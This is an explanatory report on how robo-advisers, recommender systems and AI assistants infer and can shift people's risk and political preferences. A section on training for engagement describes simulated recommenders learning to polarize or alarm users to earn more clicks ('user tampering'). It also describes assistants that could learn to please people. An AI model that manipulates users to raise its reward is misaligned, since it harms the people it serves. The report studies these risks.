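The funds that a platform offered also helped predict its advice. For the cautious investor, a platform whose share of stock funds was 10 percentage points higher recommended putting about 8 points more in stocks. This resembles the influence of human advisers' own portfolios, but matching between clients and advisers can't explain it here, because every platform advised the same three men. The range of funds may still not be the cause, since a firm that favors stocks will probably both offer more stock funds and recommend more of them.

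### Reversing the order of the answers

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a robo-adviser's questionnaire can change the preference it records. They first asked 3,146 experienced American investors how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year. When the answers ran from the smallest loss to the largest, 28% chose the largest, $40,000, compared with 39% when the order was reversed. Reversing the order had almost no effect on answers to factual questions, such as age, which suggests that people rely on the order when they are unsure of their answer.

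The researchers then ran a trial with 7,141 clients of the Chinese robo-adviser. Clients with even account numbers saw the most cautious answer to each question first, and clients with odd numbers saw the boldest first. Putting the bold answers first raised the average score by 3.35 points and the share of clients in the boldest category from 48% to 57%. It cut the number in the most cautious category from 161 to 78. Among clients who joined after the trial, when the order no longer depended on the account number, odd and even accounts scored about the same.

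The effect on investments is less certain. Among clients who bought the service's managed strategies, those who saw the bold answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy, or about 12% of the average purchase. This difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test. Clients who saw the bold answers first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any managed strategy. Yan and colleagues suspect that the higher scores led some people to strategies they found too risky, so they backed out. If so, those who did buy were probably bolder to begin with, which would explain part of the extra 3,280 yuan.

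The trial can't show which order gives the better answer. Yan and colleagues call the higher scores inflated, but if people favour whatever comes first, putting the cautious options first makes scores too low. The robo-adviser had to choose some order, and its original choice was already moving thousands of clients towards caution. A firm that earned more from risky funds could push clients towards risk by reversing the list.

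### Learning from choices and asking again

A robo-adviser could also infer a client's risk aversion from her portfolio choices, as Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues have modelled. In its basic form, this means using the portfolio formula in reverse. If the saver chooses 50% in stocks, for example, her γ is about 3.1 with the earlier market figures. But this assumes that she expects the same 5% premium as the robo-adviser. If she expects only 3%, her γ is about 1.9, and she would want about 83% in stocks if she came to share the robo-adviser's forecast. The robo-adviser can't tell from one choice whether she is cautious or pessimistic. More choices help only if it also knows how her expectations change, and those expectations may well fall after a crash, just when she sells.

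The service also has to decide how often to ask her. Capponi (2023), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, presents a model in which clients' risk preferences change over time and the robo-adviser interacts with them repeatedly. Asking too rarely leaves the portfolio out of date, while asking too often wastes the client's time. A simplified version of the trade-off is:

**yearly cost = cost of asking / years between questions + k × drift² × years between questions / 2**

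Here k, the multiplier in the earlier formula for the yearly loss from a wrong stock share, is about $5,000 for the saver. Drift is how far her best stock share typically moves in a year. Suppose drift is 5 percentage points and each round of questions costs her the equivalent of $25 in time and annoyance.

| How often it asks | Cost of asking per year | Cost of an outdated portfolio per year | Total |
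|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | $300 | $1 | $301 |
| Every two years | $13 | $13 | $25 |
| Every ten years | $3 | $63 | $65 |

With these invented figures, the best interval is about two years, which is also how often the Chinese robo-adviser usually prompts clients to retake its questionnaire. The service should ask sooner if the saver's circumstances change suddenly.

The table leaves out random error in her answers. If each answer typically misses her best share by 10 points, and the robo-adviser always adopts the latest one, the error costs her another $50 a year no matter how often it asks. That is more than the cost of drift over two years, so she would gain more from better questions than from more frequent ones. The robo-adviser could also combine her answers. After two years, the best mix gives 60% weight to the new answer and 40% to the old one, which would cut the cost of error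 just after asking from $50 to about $30.

In this calculation, the saver's taste can change, but the robo-adviser's questions and advice don't change it. It also counts any lasting change in her answers as a change in her taste. If the service reversed the order of its answer choices between two rounds, she could move up a category though her taste hadn't changed, and the robo-adviser would give her more stocks.

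## How can learning from behaviour change what people want?

A robo-adviser could stop asking clients about risk and learn from their behaviour instead. But that behaviour depends partly on what the service has already shown them or chosen for them, so the service would be learning partly from its own decisions. In the mildest case, it misjudges a client's preferences but doesn't change them. In other cases, the preferences change too. Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, and it is much stronger for changes in what people click on than for changes in what they want.

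### A default confirms itself

Suppose an investment app starts every client at 70% in stocks and lets her change the figure at any time. The saver never does. If the app counts this as her choice, it can run the portfolio formula in reverse, with the same market figures as before:

**γ = premium / (variance × stock share) = 0.05 / (0.0324 × 0.70) ≈ 2.2**

If the app had started her at 40% and she had left that alone too, the same calculation would give about 3.9. She is the same person and has done nothing in either case, so the result only reflects the app's default.

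More data of this kind doesn't help. When she opens a second account, the app uses its estimate of 2.2 to set the starting share, which is 70% again. She leaves that unchanged too, so the app now has two observations that agree. A retest would give the same answer every time, which would make the estimate look very stable.

The error also affects averages. Suppose a firm's clients would choose 50% in stocks on average if they thought about it, but three-quarters of them never change the default. If the other quarter are typical, the average client will hold 65% in stocks under the 70% default and 42.5% under the 40% default. Two firms with identical clients but different defaults could each conclude that their own default suits their clients.

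Leaving a default alone can still be informative, but only if the client has considered the setting. Suppose the saver values the time and bother of changing the figure at $25, and compares this with one year's loss from holding the wrong share. By the earlier formula for that loss, she would keep the 70% default if her best share were between about 62% and 79%. If she does keep it, the app could infer that her γ is between about 2.0 and 2.5. A client who tries 50% and then goes back to 70% has given the app much better evidence than one who never opened the page.

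Many people stay with a default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied American users of X (formerly Twitter). At the start, 76% had the default feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, and 24% had the chronological one. Some of the 76% surely preferred the default, so the figure is an upper limit on how many had never decided. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education and more frequent users of X. An app that learned only from clients who changed their settings would avoid measuring the effect of its own default, but those clients might not be typical.

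So far, the app has estimated the saver's preference wrongly but hasn't changed it. Her preference may change later. She may get used to the swings of a portfolio that is 70% stocks after several good years, or a crash may put her off stocks permanently.

### Predicted ratings act as anchors

Many recommender systems predict how many stars a user will give a film, show her the prediction, and later ask for her own rating. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the prediction influences the rating by asking people to rate films they had already rated. People mostly repeated their old ratings when they saw no prediction, but when they saw one that was a point higher or lower than their old rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. However, users could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

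These people had seen the films some time ago, so they may have used the prediction to help them remember. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), avoided this problem by having people rate something they had just watched. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a TV comedy and rated it out of 5. Most of them also saw what looked like a personal prediction of their rating, but the researchers had made it up:

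| Prediction shown | When | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Before the episode | 3.48 |
| 4.5 | After the episode | 3.43 |
| None | – | 3.22 |
| 4.5, with tentative wording | Before the episode | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | After the episode | 2.88 |
| 1.5, with tentative wording | Before the episode | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | Before the episode | 2.78 |

Among people who saw a confident prediction beforehand, those shown a high number rated the episode 0.70 points higher than those shown a low one. When the wording was tentative and described the system as in an early stage of development, the gap fell to 0.25, a difference that could easily be chance.

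In a second experiment, 197 people watched shows that a real recommender system had picked for them, and the researchers raised or lowered some of its predicted ratings by 1.5 points. Measured against the system's original predictions, people's ratings were about half a point higher when the prediction had been raised than when it had been lowered. Unaltered predictions made no detectable difference. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction. The first two experiments imply a smaller effect of roughly 0.2 points per point. The journal version is *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

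Seeing the prediction after the episode affected people's ratings about as much as seeing it before, so the prediction could affect ratings without changing how much people enjoyed the show. It seems to have influenced them while they were deciding on a rating. As with a leading question, whether that counts as a changed preference depends on whether they had a definite opinion beforehand.

The effect extends beyond star ratings. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk on the same line of research, reports that recommendations also affect how much people will pay for an item. That finding makes the effect more important commercially, but it doesn't show that people's tastes changed, since even digits from a social security number can influence what people say they would pay.

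The altered ratings then become training data. Suppose the saver would give a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4. With a pull of 0.35, she gives it 3.35. The system appears to have missed by 0.65 stars when it really missed by a full star, so it looks about a third more accurate than it is. Now suppose it moves its prediction for the next similar film halfway towards her last rating. Its true error becomes:

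**next error = error × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.35)) = 0.675 × error**

After three films, the error has fallen from 1 star to about 0.31, compared with about 0.13 without anchoring. Anchoring slows the system's learning but doesn't prevent it, because each rating is still closer to her taste than to the prediction. The result would be worse if her taste also moved towards the predictions, since the system would settle on a figure between her original taste and its first guess.

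The system also uses her ratings to make predictions for other people, and Cosley and colleagues point out that influenced opinions may be less useful for this. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, say that the distorted ratings contaminate users' later input to the system. Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that an algorithm designed to do this worked badly, probably because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in the rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so subtracting an average effect would make some people's ratings less accurate.

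### Choosing what people see

A recommender system can also influence behaviour by deciding which options appear. Suppose the saver likes stock and bond funds equally and picks at random from those her app shows her. If 60% of the funds on the screen are bond funds, about 60% of her purchases will be too. If the app then matches the next screen to her purchases, it will keep showing about 60% bond funds, so the original mix persists much as a default would.

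Many systems give extra space to whatever a user chooses most. Suppose an investor has no preference between bond funds and stock funds, so she buys them in the proportions an app shows her. If she buys three bond funds for every two stock funds and the app squares that ratio, the next screen shows nine bond funds for every four stock funds. After three rounds, the share of bond funds has risen from 60% to 69%, 84% and then 96%, and her purchases look like those of a very cautious investor.

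Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this kind of loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommender systems, describes their design. Each simulated user gets a true benefit, or utility, from each item but knows it only imperfectly. At every step she picks one item from a list, paying more attention to some positions than others. The system trains once in one version of the simulation, while in the other it keeps retraining on choices that its own recommendations have influenced.

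Retraining made users behave more alike than they would have if each had received the recommendations that best matched her underlying preferences, with no corresponding gain in utility. Users' choices can therefore converge even when recommendations serve their tastes no better, and a company that saw only the choices might think it had discovered what most people like.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

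In the experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active users to keep their feed on either the chronological or the algorithmic setting, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders posts and adds some from other accounts. It also contained more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations.

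Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable with the algorithm on, compared with 20% with it off. Switching it on had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

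Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the experiment largely rules out a full reversal of the original shift towards more conservative opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises partly because the algorithm affects whom people follow. At the end of the study, about 12% of those who switched it on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed based on their follow lists would also have shown them about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who turn the algorithm off keep their follow lists, so they still see much of what it helped them find.

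This explanation is plausible, but the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. The difference in effects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. It is also unclear how far the follow lists reflect lasting preferences, because users deliberately follow an account once and it then stays on their list by default.

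An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The X results suggest that this kind of test can miss influence the algorithm has already had. Another experiment on X used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between parties up or down the feed. This changed affective polarization, so the order of a feed can change how people feel about the other party when researchers target such posts directly.

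Research on YouTube's recommendations found less influence on opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers used a website that looked like YouTube and had its real videos and recommendations, so they could alter the recommendations without the company's help. Participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose from four recommendations at a time and could watch up to five videos. One algorithm mostly recommended videos with the same political slant as the video just watched, while the other recommended an even mix. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), explains the design.

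In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* (Liu et al.), the recommendation algorithm changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but it had little effect on their political attitudes. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the result is good evidence against large effects from a single session but weak evidence about years of viewing. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether some people are especially susceptible.

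| Experiment | Behaviour | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| X, switching the algorithm on | More engagement, more conservative accounts followed | Policy opinions became more conservative; no detectable change in party support |
| X, switching it off | No clear change | No detectable change |
| Facebook and Instagram, switching it off | Less engagement | No detectable change |
| YouTube-like site, slanted or balanced recommendations | Different videos watched | Little change |

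People's clicks can change because the options on the screen have changed. A change in attitude means that people judge something differently, such as a war or a criminal investigation. To find a changed preference, researchers would need to offer people the same wide choice before and after they used a system and see whether they wanted something different. None of these experiments did quite that. The X study came closest. Its participants ranked policy issues, and those who switched the algorithm on gave conservative priorities more weight.

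### Why training for engagement can reward changing people

In the cases so far, a system could influence people without increasing its reward. But if a developer rewards long-run engagement, changing users can increase the system's reward. Suppose a finance app shows the saver one article a day for two days and is rewarded for her clicks. She has a 40% chance of clicking on a calm explainer and a 30% chance of clicking on an alarming story about the market. But seeing one alarming story makes her anxious and raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 70%.

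| Articles shown | Expected clicks, day 1 | Expected clicks, day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two explainers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two alarming stories | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A system trained to get the most clicks each day will show the explainers. One trained to get the most clicks over two days will show the alarming stories first, because they lose a few clicks on the first day but make her easier to engage on the second. It can learn by trial and error that this order earns more clicks, without understanding anxiety.

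Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a larger version with political news. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies suggesting that seeing opposing views on social media can polarize people.

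The system learned through Q-learning, a standard method that uses trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists had no side to become more attached to, and the system mostly showed them what they already liked. For the strongly left-wing user, each right-wing article brought 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, but could help raise the chance of a click on every later left-wing article by as much as 0.35.

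Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if training leads it to make a recommendation that it would not have made if recommendations couldn't change users. This separates tampering from ordinary personalisation, because a system that only learned what people liked would make the same recommendations either way.

Training repeatedly led to tampering, even though a much simpler system earned similar rewards. The simpler system recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source. This suggests that a company might lose little engagement by choosing a safer system. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the simpler system's random recommendations included some opposing articles, so it also polarized users to some extent.

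Rewarding only the next click would stop the app in the two-day example from sacrificing a click today to get more tomorrow, but the app could still make the saver anxious. If her initial chance of clicking on the alarming story were 45%, an app rewarded only for today's click would choose that story over the explainer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found in a simulation that short-horizon systems also shifted users' preferences, though less than long-horizon ones did.

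Short-horizon training is therefore meant to remove the planning, but the incentive can remain. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it. A system that considers one day at a time may never act on the incentive to make a saver anxious, but the incentive is still there because an anxious saver would click more. They warn that an apparently harmless change in the training method can cause the system to start acting on such an incentive.

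One such change is population-based training, in which a developer trains many versions of a system and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Suppose each version of the finance app learns only from the next click, but every month the company copies the versions with the most clicks. A version that happens to make its users anxious will get more clicks, so the company will copy it, even though no version learns from anything beyond the next click.

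Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which one option loses half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. A learner that maximises only its score in the current round should never take it. Simple learners almost never did, but population-based training often produced learners that took it regularly, especially when the population was large. This training compares learners with one another, which would usually explain the result because the comparison rewards longer-term success. However, a short-horizon Q-learning system took the option 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. It tended to repeat its previous action, so it often took the option in the same round that it received the point for taking it the round before, and it therefore overestimated how good the option was.

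Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which articles changed users' interests and influenced which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers stress that they built these changes into the environment, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase them. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news recommender.

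All of this evidence about training incentives comes from simulations in which researchers decided how the simulated people would change. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit a way to change people when one exists. Real users may be harder to influence, or a company may have too little data to learn how to influence them. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use this kind of long-horizon training, so the incentive is probably present in real products. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice.

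### From feeds to assistants that talk

The problem with defaults also applies to AI assistants. If an assistant writes "comfortable with 70% in stocks" in its memory because the saver didn't object to a suggestion, every later conversation can start from that figure. The anchoring results probably apply too, since an assistant can easily tell her that she seems like a 7 out of 10 for risk before asking what she thinks. If she would have said 5 and the suggestion moved her 0.2 to 0.35 of the way towards 7, she would say between 5.4 and 5.7. The experiments didn't test risk scores or conversation, so those figures are only a guide. The effect of tentative wording may be more useful, because assistants often state their guesses confidently.

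It is harder to predict how persuasive an assistant would be. An assistant can write an argument for one user and answer her objections, while a feed can only choose from posts that other people have written, so the small effects on YouTube don't show that an assistant's influence would be small. But the saver can also ask an assistant why it recommends a fund, or tell it that it has misunderstood her, and a feed gives its users fewer ways to do either.

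The political results don't apply directly to financial preferences either. Seven weeks on X changed people's opinions about current events but not their party loyalty, which they may hold more firmly. The saver has never settled on a percentage to keep in stocks, so that figure may be easier to change than her party loyalty. Her general dislike of large losses may be harder to change, since people's scores on long risk questionnaires are quite stable.

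Assistants also learn from different data than video platforms do. A platform can observe thousands of choices by one person, while the saver may decide how to invest her $100,000 only once, so an assistant has little chance to learn by trial and error how to influence her in particular. But its developer can train it on the reactions of millions of users. If the reward is their approval or continued use, the assistant can learn ways of talking that make people in general easier to please.

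Turning off personalisation may not undo the influence. On X, people kept following the accounts they had added. The saver would still own the funds she had bought, and might still believe she is a bold investor. If a new assistant read her account history, several years of purchases would support that belief.

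## How well do language models find out what people want?

An assistant that doesn't trust the saver's account history can ask her what she wants. Language models are fairly good at interviewing people who have clear preferences, but they do worse when people are confused or contradict themselves. In the closest test that used people's own preferences, an hour-long interview didn't help a model predict their choices.

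### Choosing the next question

To learn a user's preferences through conversation, an assistant repeatedly chooses a question, interprets the answer, and updates its profile of the user, until another question isn't worth asking. Unlike the questions on a fixed form, each question can depend on the answers so far.

The usual rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer will reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most on average. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) uses this rule to find out what a group prefers, and *BED-LLM* (2025) uses it to choose the questions that a language model asks one person.

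Suppose the assistant thinks the saver's γ is equally likely to be 2 or 4. It considers asking whether she could live with losing $20,000 in a year, and expects a "yes" with probability 0.8 if her γ is 2 and 0.3 if it is 4. The overall chance of a "yes" is therefore 0.55. The gain is:

**expected information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if γ were known**

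Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. For a "yes" with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The question's expected gain is then H(0.55) − (H(0.8) + H(0.3)) / 2, or 0.993 − 0.802, which is about 0.19 bits. The first term is high when the assistant can't predict her answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability that has nothing to do with γ, such as that caused by a careless reading of the question. A question therefore has no value if everyone answers it at random or if everyone answers it the same way.

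A "yes" would raise the probability that her γ is 2 from 50% to 73%, and a "no" would lower it to 22%. If another question had "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its expected gain would be only about 0.01 bits, so the assistant should ask about the $20,000. The assistant would need three "yes" answers to questions as informative as this one, with independent errors, to be 95% sure.

The calculation assumes that her answer reports a fixed preference that the question doesn't alter. If the emphasis on loss makes her more cautious, her "no" partly reflects the wording, but the assistant treats it entirely as evidence about her. The rule could even favour one-sided questions. If a company judges its questions by how well the responses predict people's later answers, a question that pushes people into a position will do well if they then stay consistent with it, as did the students who based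 their later prices on an arbitrary first one.

The assistant also needs realistic values for probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.3. *BED-LLM* describes the related difficulty of making the calculated gain match the uncertainty that the language model actually shows after an answer.

### Interviews with assigned preferences

Takayanagi and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a financial interviewer. They recruited 64 people through a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor and answered the model's questions as that investor. Each story contained three preferences, such as a wish for regular dividends, but didn't list them. The model asked questions until it judged that it had covered everything, typically after about five minutes. It then wrote a profile, and the researchers checked how many of the three preferences the profile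 captured. A human expert interviewed three participants for each story.

| Assigned investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, interested in healthcare | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, wants a steady income | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Risk-taking, looks for undervalued companies | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Guessing would score about 0.50, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. The expert's scores are imprecise because each is based on only nine preferences, so one more mistake would lower a score of 0.89 to 0.78. But this imprecision is too small to explain the gap for the risk-taking investor.

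Some errors came from the participants. They confused growth stocks, which investors expect to grow quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap. They also confused cyclical companies, whose profits rise and fall with the economy, with non-cyclical ones. The risk-taking investor wanted undervalued companies in cyclical sectors, so these mistakes would have hurt that profile most.

The model also sometimes made up preferences, recording something other than what a participant had said because its instructions or the earlier conversation outweighed the participant's words. This was more likely when participants were unsure or contradicted themselves. For example, someone might ask for non-cyclical stocks and also for companies that sell non-essential goods, even though sales of those goods usually fall in a recession.

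In the second stage, participants discussed four stocks with the assistant and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Among the 29 people who tried the assistant both with and without a profile, the correlation was 0.11 without one and 0.31 with one. It was 0.48 when the profile had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't.

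Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that after a failed interview, the assistant directs people to the wrong stocks. This may well be true, but the evidence is weak. The published averages imply that only about seven of the 29 interviews failed. A participant who confused growth with value stocks could also have given misleading answers and then ranked the stocks badly, whatever the assistant said.

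Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. They rated the assistant's understanding of their needs at 5.72 out of 7 when it had a profile and 5.76 when it didn't. Another 31 people compared an extroverted assistant with a conscientious one. The extroverted assistant tended to overlook serious drawbacks, and people's rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it (a correlation of 0.12, against 0.26 for the conscientious one). Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted assistant again. User satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether an assistant has understood someone.

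Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even when it came out in 2024, and today's best models would probably invent fewer preferences and notice more contradictions. The role-play is a more lasting limitation. The researchers gave every participant definite preferences so that they had a correct answer to score against, but the saver may not have a definite preference to find.

### People's own preferences

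*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) used people's own preferences and stronger models. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions about their lives and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas that set one value or duty against another. GPT-5 read the interviews and tried to predict their answers to the dilemmas.

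| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Follow-ups tailored to the person worked no better than four fixed ones.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model check the transcripts. For 85% of GPT-5's errors, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. The transcripts did contain information about personality, since GPT-5 guessed people's personality types correctly 54% of the time with the follow-ups and 33% without them. But people had mostly described their values and fears in general terms, which rarely shows what they would choose in a particular dilemma. Likewise, an hour of conversation about the saver's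 life might show that she is careful without showing whether she wants 40% or 60% in stocks.

Su and colleagues suggest asking about situations that closely resemble the decision. This is plausible, and the question about losing $20,000 is an example for investing. However, their fixed follow-ups already did this to some extent and didn't improve the predictions.

The study was small and didn't include choices about risk. People might also answer some of the dilemmas differently on another day, which would limit how accurate any predictor could be. Interviews seem to work better for predicting survey answers. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which models that had read two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers nearly as consistently as the people did when retested.

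*AI and My Values* (2026) tested whether a model could infer people's values from casual chats. Its estimates correlated at about 0.58 with their answers to a standard survey. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% thought the one based on the survey represented them better. The model sometimes treated silence on a subject as a sign that the person didn't care about it. In one such case, its fluent explanation made a participant doubt his own view, so even showing users an inferred profile can shape their preferences.

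### Systems that choose their own questions

Much of the work on open-ended elicitation goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues, in which a language model asks questions in ordinary language. According to Su and colleagues, this approach brought no significant gain for moral preferences. Newer systems give the model more structure. For example, in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films and delete one detail at a time. They train a model to ask the question that would recover each missing detail, so it learns to ask about genres before directors.

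*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing portfolios that keeps the user's profile separate from the language model. The profile consists of 200 weighted guesses about what the user cares about, such as risk, fees and income. Each guess implies a ranking of the available portfolios, and the system asks the question that should most reduce the disagreement among these rankings. It can ask the user to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, or confirm a rule such as a limit on volatility. The language model words the questions and interprets free-text answers. If a user writes that she loves volatility, the system gives more weight to the guesses in which she tolerates risk. It stops asking questions once the rankings have agreed for several rounds.

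The system also starts with expectations from a survey of American investors, so it might infer that someone who owns cryptocurrency is fairly willing to take risks. Typical users therefore have fewer questions to answer, but the system could be wrong about a cautious person who inherited some bitcoin.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, with 50 conversations for each and 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended portfolio falls short of the one that best fits the investor's hidden preferences. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two earlier methods. After five questions, it was 0.04. Its advantage over ordinary language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, was less consistent. For some investors, questions beyond the first few made the recommendation worse again, so stopping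 at the right time matters for accuracy as well as convenience.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the investors, whose hidden preferences stayed fixed throughout. Expected information gain also assumes fixed preferences. A real saver may change her mind while comparing two portfolios, and these results can't show how well GUIDE would work if she did. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), which also used simulated users, found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences in conversation, though their success varied a lot between tasks.

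In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) used real people's answers to the World Values Survey. Their system asks a person a few of the survey's questions and predicts their other answers. It chooses each question by how much the answer should improve those predictions, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to help only a small fraction as much as the first. On average, it asked about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy that came from knowing all of someone's answers, while two questions were enough to achieve 70%.

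That improvement seems small, however. VISTA's predictions were 1.65 percentage points more accurate than a standard adaptive test's, which kept 42% of the improvement. If both percentages refer to the same total, knowing all of someone's answers added only about three points. On a different survey, VISTA needed about a quarter of the questions to keep 63% of the improvement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting survey answers is different from predicting behaviour, so a short conversation that works for one may not work for the other.

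### How much weight to give one answer

A model can record an answer correctly and still rely on it too much. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models with the details of 800 American households. A survey had asked the same person in each household a question about financial risk, with four possible answers, in 2007 and again in 2009. The researchers gave each model the person's 2007 circumstances twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and asked what share of the person's savings should be in stocks.

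When the two answers differed, the recommended share changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same request changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. In the larger sample of people who answered both times, 41% changed their answer. Some had probably changed their attitude, since the 2008 crisis came between the two surveys, but some of the difference was surely noise.

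Bakshi and colleagues compared the models with a standard way of allowing for noise:

**best estimate = typical answer for similar people + λ × (her answer − typical answer for similar people)**

Here λ is the weight that her answer deserves. It depends on the answer's reliability, which they put at 0.47, and on how much of the variation in answers age, income and other facts already predict, which was 0.21:

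λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

If people like the saver typically choose level 2 and she chooses level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.3. The models reacted to her answer much more strongly than this estimate justifies. Five of the seven gave it about as much weight as when the researchers told them it was very reliable. Allowing for noise would have made the changes in their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller.

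But this correction moves people towards the average for others like them, which could be unfair to someone who really is unusual. Telling the models that the answer was noisy made some of them steadier, but they also relied more on age. They recommended 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, to people who had said they would take no risk.

Asking the client one clarifying question worked better, reducing the average change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when she corrected her answer. The models still adjusted their advice when she confirmed that her attitude had changed. The client's replies were scripted, so the test doesn't show how often real people would notice and correct a mistake.

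Language models also tend to neglect risk capacity. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models base their investment advice almost entirely on the risk that clients say they want, and give too little weight to age, income and how soon clients will need the money.

### What past conversations reveal

An assistant can also infer preferences from old conversations instead of asking questions. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested models on preferences that users had only hinted at, and versions of GPT-5 got 40% to 55% right. Across the models tested, accuracy was lower for preferences that went against stereotypes. For example, a model could easily misread a retired woman who enjoys risky investments.

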